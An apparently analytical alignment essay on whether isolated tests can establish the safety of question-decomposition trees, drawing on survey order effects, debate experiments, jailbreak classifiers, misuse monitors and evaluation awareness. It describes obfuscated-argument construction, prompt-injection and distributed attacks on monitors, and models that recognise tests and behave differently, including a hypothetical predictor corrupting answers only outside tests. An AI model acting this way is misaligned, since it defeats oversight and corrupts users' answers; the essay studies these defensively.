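Refusal has an advantage over testing because a broad rule can exclude a threat nobody has found yet. But somebody has to recognise the topic first. The torture threat arrives as the output of a routine check, and the copy may have to read most of the proof to see what it is about. A critic pointed out that a situation may arise with stronger reasons to break the rule than any in the training data. Some predictors would still follow the rule there and others would not, and the designers can't tell from the training data which kind they have.

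Another critic objected that moral and social progress seems impossible without political questions, so a tree that refuses them might speed up science and technology while giving no help with using them wisely. The defender accepted this. He believed people reason so badly about politics that the first system should stick to research and leave politics to a more advanced successor.

He found decision theory harder to give up. A rival or a potential partner might present the tree's users with a threat or an offer, and they would have to respond without its help. He also thought solving the rest of the alignment problem would probably require a good deal of decision theory. He hoped researchers could do that work while avoiding its most dangerous parts, as he believed careful people already had, but admitted his answer was inadequate. He conceded that these safeguards would also make the tree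 slower and less capable than its competitors, so people might not use it.

### Whether anything is searching for dangerous questions

The defender argued that, given the same number of books, an adversary recommending them is far more likely to convert somebody than random picks from a library. He understood Christiano to believe that deliberate safeguards should use computing power more efficiently than accidental dangers do, so that a larger tree would be safer. An adversary with its own computing power removes much of that advantage.

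Taylor relied on the same difference when she restricted her system to questions that come up in normal use and to weak searches. If the questions in the tree come from the same source as those in the test, and nobody is choosing among them, the sampling arithmetic holds, so 100 million clean tests are strong evidence.

But a search can select for harm even if nobody intends any. Suppose a node asks a program to write a million arguments about the dam and return the one that readers will find most convincing. On average, one argument in a million is manipulative, and readers always find it more convincing than the honest ones. A tester who samples the arguments at random will almost never see a manipulative one. The node will receive one 63% of the time, because that is the chance that a million arguments include at least one.

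The designer could test the winning arguments instead of a random sample, and would soon find the manipulative ones. If the designer then retrained the program until its winning arguments passed, the tester might be unable to recognise some of the manipulation that remained. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts a similar effect in research by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

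Banning every search would avoid this, but much useful work, such as finding a proof, a drug or a bridge design, means searching many candidates for the best one. The defender's rulebook forbids only open-ended searches, but it is hard to tell in advance which searches are open-ended. His own example of a dangerous search began with a researcher checking a model for mistakes.

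## Evidence from people who judge questions or arguments in parts

A direct experiment on context-independence would need texts that manipulate some of their readers. One group would read each text alone, and another would read it in a working question tree, among the replies to their own sub-questions. The experimenters would then compare how often each group gave corrupted answers. In the studies below, survey researchers changed the order of questions, and alignment researchers gave people arguments in pieces. None of them tried to corrupt a participant's judgement, so the results are about changed or wrong answers.

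### The same question after a different question

In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. When each man was asked about first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When each was asked about second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the order of the questions alone shrank the gap from 18 points to three.

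David Moore analysed this and three other Gallup experiments in 2002, and *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reprints his data. The table shows the other three experiments and leaves out people who gave no definite answer.

| Question | Yes, when asked first | Yes, when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Is Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy? (1995) | 48% | 41% |
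| Is Bob Dole honest and trustworthy? (1995) | 69% | 71% |
| Do many or almost all white people dislike black people? (1996) | 42% | 54% |
| Do many or almost all black people dislike white people? (1996) | 46% | 56% |
| Should Pete Rose be eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame? (1999) | 66% | 54% |
| Should Joe Jackson be eligible for it? (1999) | 48% | 36% |

Answers about Clinton and Gore moved closer together, while answers about Gingrich and Dole moved apart. Both answers about racial hostility went up, and both answers about baseball went down. Someone who knew only that order matters could not have predicted the direction of any of these changes.

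Wang and Busemeyer did find one regularity. For two questions A and B, the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other should be the same in both orders:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

The two sides come to 22.1% and 22.5% for Clinton and Gore, but 34% and 19% for the baseball players. Wang and Busemeyer had expected the rule to fail for the players, because it assumes that only the first answer changes the context of the second, and the interviewers reminded people before each question why that player was banned. A node in a question tree receives new information with every reply, which is closer to the baseball survey, so a designer can't count on the rule.

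Some order effects are much larger. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) cite this result in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, where they also report repeating two other old experiments with a total of 25,640 people in 12 countries.

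The first asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In the United States, asking about unions first raised support for spending by businesses by about five points. The usual explanation of this order effect is that people who have just allowed one side to spend money feel it is fair to allow the other side too. The effect appeared in six of the seven samples where people favoured one side over the other, and in none of the four where they didn't.

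In the second experiment, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had first considered a pregnancy with a likely serious birth defect. The drop ranged from three points in Sweden to 21 in one German sample, and only Japan showed no clear effect. Reversing the order hardly changed answers about the birth defect. Checking a pair of questions in only one order can therefore miss an effect that appears in the other. The effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where the two leading explanations predicted none, so researchers don't yet know why it happens.

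Other experiments have found no order effects. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, one about Germany and one about Europe, and the order made no difference to the answers. Order effects are common enough that a designer should expect some, but most pairs of questions may be free of them.

All these effects depend on a person still having the first question in mind when they read the second. A node in the plain tree has four earlier replies in mind when it reads its fifth, whereas a fresh copy has answered nothing before. The surveys therefore give no reason to doubt that a fresh copy reacts to a text as the person would. They do show that testing one reply in isolation can fail to predict how a node will react after reading several. A tester who asked only about Communist reporters would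 have expected about 37% support, and would have underestimated support by 36 points among readers who had just thought about American reporters.

Someone who remembers that American reporters want to work in Moscow may well be judging more fairly than someone who doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call those readers corrupted. The surveys don't show anyone losing the ability to judge. In the tree, too, context can change answers a great deal without any manipulative text, and an attacker who could choose the order of the replies might exploit that.

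Wording can also affect people's judgements. In *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, people gave legalising assisted dying for chronic disease an average score of 2.84 when the question used abstract terms and 3.67 when it described the situation. This effect does apply to fresh copies, because a node may paraphrase a question before passing it on.

### One step of an argument at a time

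The survey respondents saw both questions, but in an experiment that Ought (2020) reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, each judge saw only one step of an argument and had to say whether it held. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, which had to have a probability of either 90% or more or 10% or less. The expert then supported the claim with up to about four smaller claims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

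The judges never saw the review. Some read one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step. If they found any step too weak, the procedure rejected the main claim.

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judgements of separate steps did better, by an amount that depended on how Ought combined them. After seeing the data, Ought chose a strict setting in which roughly the most doubtful judge decided. At that setting, the procedure accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

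At a more ordinary setting, which required about three quarters of the judges to think a step more likely true than not, the procedure accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. (The figure of nine comes from Ought's list of errors; its figure for precision implies eight.) In eight of the nine false arguments that passed, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

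One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The judges read two quotations, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Both fit teenagers. The rest of the review makes it clear that these are adults, one of them a college graduate, but that information was scattered over several sentences and the second expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, Ought describes such cases as

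P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only q and finds the claim likely has made no mistake. The missing context would have changed the answer.

In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Every smaller claim seemed to support it. The reviewer did discuss the politics and was glad the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history. No quotation could show this reason directly, and the judges missed the difference.

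Some of the true claims failed because their evidence was indirect. A review might praise a film through two paragraphs of description without a single sentence saying the film is good. Ought also traced many rejections to mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments. But even when the writers make no mistakes, rejecting a whole argument because one step looks weak means rejecting some sound arguments. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, an argument with four sound steps fails about 34% of the time, and one with twenty fails about 88% of the time. If a designer stopped a whole tree whenever one of its texts looked unsafe, larger trees would be wrongly stopped more often for the same reason.

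These judges were wrong, but nothing had corrupted them. The experiment supports the narrow point that careful people can approve a flawed part because the problem lies outside it. The name of the engineer's son on a card passes an isolated test for a similar reason. The figure of nine in 25 can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with manipulation. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The judges also couldn't ask for more of the review, whereas a node in a question tree can ask another question when something seems to be missing.

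Letting two sides argue does not reliably make up for what the judge can't see. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with limited access to a passage read an argument for each of two answers, then a counter-argument to each, but this did not make them more accurate. A later experiment described in *Empirical Progress on Debate* used competitive debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, and judges who could not see the story at all. These judges did significantly better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The debaters' skill may explain the difference, but both experiments tested reading comprehension, and no debater in either was trying to harm the judge.

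### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters produced a harder case than missing evidence, which a better-informed reader could at least point to. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early experiments, run by a team at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The team wanted to help people without expertise get correct answers from experts. Two people who understood physics debated a physics question in front of a judge who didn't, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In the structured version, each debater broke their answer into smaller claims, and the debate moved on to one of those, until it reached something the judge could assess.

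Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a later report on this work, describe a problem that remained after they improved the rules. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They give examples but no failure rate, so the experiments show that people can build such arguments but not how often a judge would be fooled by them.

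A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a bridge is unsafe, and a dishonest debater wants to argue that it is safe. They pick a statement that has nothing to do with the bridge and that nobody present can check, such as that a coin in a locked box shows heads. Then they make two claims:

1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, the bridge is safe.

Together these claims imply that the bridge is safe, so at least one is false. The first is false if the coin shows tails, and the second is false if it shows heads. (In formal logic, the second is false only if the coin shows heads and the bridge is unsafe.) The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can only give each claim a 50% chance of being false.

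The dishonest debater can now defend each claim with a new coin and two new claims. The first is that the old claim is true if the new coin shows heads. The second is that if the first is true, so is the old claim. If the old claim is true, both new ones are true. If it is false, exactly one of the new ones is false, and the new coin determines which. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds, counting the first, there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and checking 100 raises that only to about 10%. A judge would recognize the coins as a trick, but the physics debaters used relevant statements that an honest person might also have made.

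Distrusting long arguments in which everything depends on every step would often mean distrusting the honest debater, whose arguments in these debates were often like that too. In two of the debates, the debaters had expanded less than half of the argument and already had around 30 claims each. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

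Writing out the whole argument would help if it were short enough, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may not be. A computation that is short in the form an AI system uses can become far too long for the system to write out in steps a person can judge.

A comment under *Debate update* says that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in a question tree is a way of dividing a question that includes sub-questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree that divides the question badly and gets the wrong answer can then look just like one that divides it well and gets the right answer, unless somebody unpacks the entire tree. Taylor's disagreement search would probably have trouble here as well, because it needs the good predictor to give a definite answer at each branch, and in an obfuscated argument the honest side doesn't know which branch to follow.

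The result is limited as evidence about unsafe questions, though, because an obfuscated argument always contains at least one false claim or faulty inference, which a test could expose if it happened to land on it. The flaw is hard to find among so many sound claims and inferences, just as a rare unsafe question is hard to find in a large sample. With a context-dependent attack, by contrast, testing every part separately may find nothing.

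The debates produced a closer parallel. Some dishonest debaters made only correct claims that together gave a misleading impression, and the honest debater lost because the rules required an objection to one particular claim. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims in that round, so the judge could consider them together. The corresponding test for a question tree would give a reader the node's whole input, but it would have the same drawback that the number of possible inputs is enormous. The judge in these debates also only had to avoid a false conclusion, not withstand a text that corrupts its reader.

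### Prover-estimator debate

In AISI's description of the obfuscated-arguments problem, the dishonest debater's strategy takes little effort, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem to answer it. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is meant to even out the effort. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to identify the false one. In the coin example, an honest estimator could give each claim 50% without losing for not knowing what is in the box.

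The guarantee is mathematical and assumes stability. Roughly, a true claim must have an argument that still works when the estimated probabilities are slightly off. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps all to be true doesn't qualify, because lowering each step from certainty to 99.9% leaves the conclusion with a probability of 37%. An argument that rests on the average of 1,000 measurements might qualify, since small errors in a few of them barely change the average.

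Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that people could trust arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. If an argument of 10,000 steps fails only when at least 5% of them are faulty, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a fault in a bad one. If one faulty step can ruin the argument and it contains only one, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. It is unclear how many important questions have arguments that can tolerate a few faults. One commenter was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that divide questions into parts. The commenter was more interested in experiments.

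The protocol also starts from the person's judgement of the smallest claims. If reading one of those claims could manipulate the person, better estimates of whether the claims are true would not protect that person.

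## Evidence from language models: checking single messages and whole exchanges

Giving thousands of people texts that might corrupt their judgement would be unethical. But researchers routinely test such texts on language models, and some of the companies that run the models publish what their safeguards caught and missed.

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible continuation, much as the person does in Taylor's description. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it into the new text, so each conversation starts with what is very nearly a fresh copy. A tester can give the model the same text 10,000 times without changing its state.

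The fresh-copy argument therefore needs no experiment for models, but experiments can measure how often surrounding text makes a harmless message harmful or a dangerous-looking one harmless.

### Forbidden answers and corrupted readers

Most of these experiments look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. A successful jailbreak does not necessarily corrupt the model's judgement, since a model that explains how to make a poison may answer the next question as well as it did before.

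Models and people also have different weaknesses. The engineer on the bridge changed her advice because of a threat to her son, but a model has no children who could be threatened. Most of the experiments also don't test the reader in isolation, because a second program judges the text from outside.

Prompt injection is a closer parallel. In this kind of attack, text the model reads while working, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to divert it from its user's task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 of these attacks on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an estimated 8.5% of the attacks succeeded at least once, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

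OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board, where messages urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, so the same messages were unsafe for one model and apparently harmless to the other. A designer would therefore have to repeat the isolated tests whenever the model at the nodes changed. Because the messages were openly improper, the experiment is not evidence about texts that do harm only in combination.

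### Checking the question and the answer together

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

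Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses of checking requests and answers separately. The parts of a request may look harmless until the model puts them together, and an answer may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. Given only the answer "Add another spoonful", for instance, a classifier has no way to distinguish advice about soup from advice about heart medicine, which could be dangerous.

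Their exchange classifier scores the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. It used 50% more compute than the separate checks, so they built a two-stage version, in which a classifier that needs less compute scores every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a better one. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the model's internal activity, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

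Red teams attacked each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight target questions. An attack worked on a question if the resulting answer met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| What the system checks | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
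|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| The whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The whole exchange, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| The whole exchange, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The whole-exchange check more than halved the rate of vulnerabilities. This is evidence against the reverse claim, that whatever is safe alone is safe in context, since a joint check might have stopped some of the attacks that got past separate checks. But the counts are small. If the two systems in the top rows were equally vulnerable, and every attempt had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Together, the three systems that check exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance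 alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

The experiment also changed several things at once. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the older system's answer checker, so it might have caught more even without seeing the question. The two systems protected different Claude models, which Cunningham and colleagues did not expect to matter much, and the later versions received different questions. The results favour joint checks but do not show how much of the improvement comes from context.

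Taylor makes the opposite claim, that what is unsafe alone is usually unsafe in context, and the refusal rates may bear on it. Cunningham and colleagues set both top systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, but in real traffic the exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the older system. This may be because some messages that look suspicious alone prove harmless when the classifier has both sides of the conversation, but a better classifier could have the same effect.

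Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one against the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### How a harmless beginning can lead to a harmful exchange

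Cunningham and colleagues faced a small version of the context problem when training the probe. Their training data had one label for each exchange, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every point while the model is writing. Two exchanges might share their first 200 words before one turns harmful and the other stays harmless. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give those 200 words a 50% chance of being harmful, even though nothing is wrong with them.

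Their solution was to give some points in the text more influence on training than others. If z_t is the probe's score at point t, with higher scores meaning more likely harm, the weight of that point is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all points s in the exchange. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and they set it to 1. A point with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as a point with a score of −3. The harmless beginning has almost no influence, so the probe can keep treating it as harmless and raise the alarm only when a later passage changes the picture. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that a single odd word would not trigger a refusal.

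The label therefore applies to the whole text, as a test result does in Taylor's format. The probe can pass the opening and still stop the exchange, while a designer who tests only the root question can judge just the opening.

### Monitors that follow a series of requests

Requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful result. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates messages that are harmful only in context from "direct harm", where a single message is enough to carry out a harmful aim and a monitor needs no context to catch it. The corresponding distinction in a question tree is between a context-dependent attack and a question that fails an isolated test.

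OpenAI evaluated Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It ran the evaluation with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The same problem arises when people generate a story one image at a time. For these stories, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends keeping all the user's requests in order and judging their accumulated meaning before producing the next image.

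The context is harder to assemble when the requests come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for this case. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. When enough suspicion has accumulated in a group, a language model reviews the most suspicious transcripts together and either allows or refuses the current request. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

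They hid cyberattacks among ordinary conversations with AI agents, spreading each attack over several accounts. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | What the monitor reviews | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related transcripts together | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
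| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related transcripts together | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reviewing transcripts together caught more attacks and caught them about 30% earlier. But the single-transcript monitor still caught more than half of the attacks in the table, even though Brown and colleagues describe such monitors as "structurally blind". In a separate comparison it caught only about 20% of these attacks, presumably because of stricter thresholds or different data. The result in the table suggests that most of the attacks contained at least one request that looked suspicious on its own, though catching them this way meant refusing some harmless conversations too.

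The reverse claim fails here less often than it would if the attacks were perfectly disguised. These results don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, because Brown and colleagues designed the requests to look innocent.

False alarms also become a problem as harmless traffic grows. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations blocks about 400 of them, which is more than the number of harmful ones. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased. A question tree with millions of nodes and a handful of dangerous combinations would be a much harder setting than either half of the table.

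Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. Some tried to persuade the language model that reviews the transcripts that nothing was wrong. The system caught 528 of the 644 attack sessions, or 82%. A checker that looks at a whole exchange is more likely to notice a dangerous combination, but it also reads everything the attacker wrote. In a tree, whoever checks a node's full input runs the same risk from it as the node does.

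A checker's input limit can also prevent it from reading a whole conversation. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares scoring each turn separately with scoring the whole conversation, using 2,400 conversations. Its detector accepts only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so the whole-conversation check omitted part of any longer conversation. It could therefore miss an attack that extends into the omitted text. The best F1 score for that check was 0.704, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

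### When the model recognises the test

An isolated test is useful only if the reader reacts to a text as it would in actual use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of this recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

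Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic looks for recognition in the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. In 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to that activity found signs that recognition had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

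The fresh-copy argument still holds for identical texts, even though the model here seems to react differently to the same question. A model that starts afresh can recognise a test only from the text in front of it. If it behaves differently in use, something in the text must have differed, perhaps an implausible file name or a tool's reply that doesn't fit the story. The tester was therefore wrong to assume that the test used the same text the model would receive later.

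OpenAI tried to avoid this by starting from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had Astra and Sol write the next turn while another program simulated their tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76%. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool replies can reveal a simulation even if the conversation is real, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A designer who tests a node with a genuine question and invented replies would have the same problem.

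It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. An isolated test of that model would therefore pass some texts that lead to bad answers in use, contrary to the reverse claim. But Anthropic noted that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

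A simpler experiment changed only what the models were told about supervision. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when the text suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, averaged over 32 values. A single added cue therefore changed many answers, though choosing sympathy over a rule is little evidence of corruption.

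Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

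The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they had matched the tests to real cases only approximately. If the result holds up, some texts that fail an isolated test would be harmless in use, so the result is evidence against Taylor's claim, not against the reverse claim.

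The predictor in a question tree might also be a language model. If the texts at real nodes include replies and test questions don't, an evil predictor could answer sensibly when there are no replies and give corrupted answers when there are. Taylor's format makes this harder because the tester can copy a complete text from an actual run, including the replies, which leaves the predictor no way to distinguish the test from the tree.
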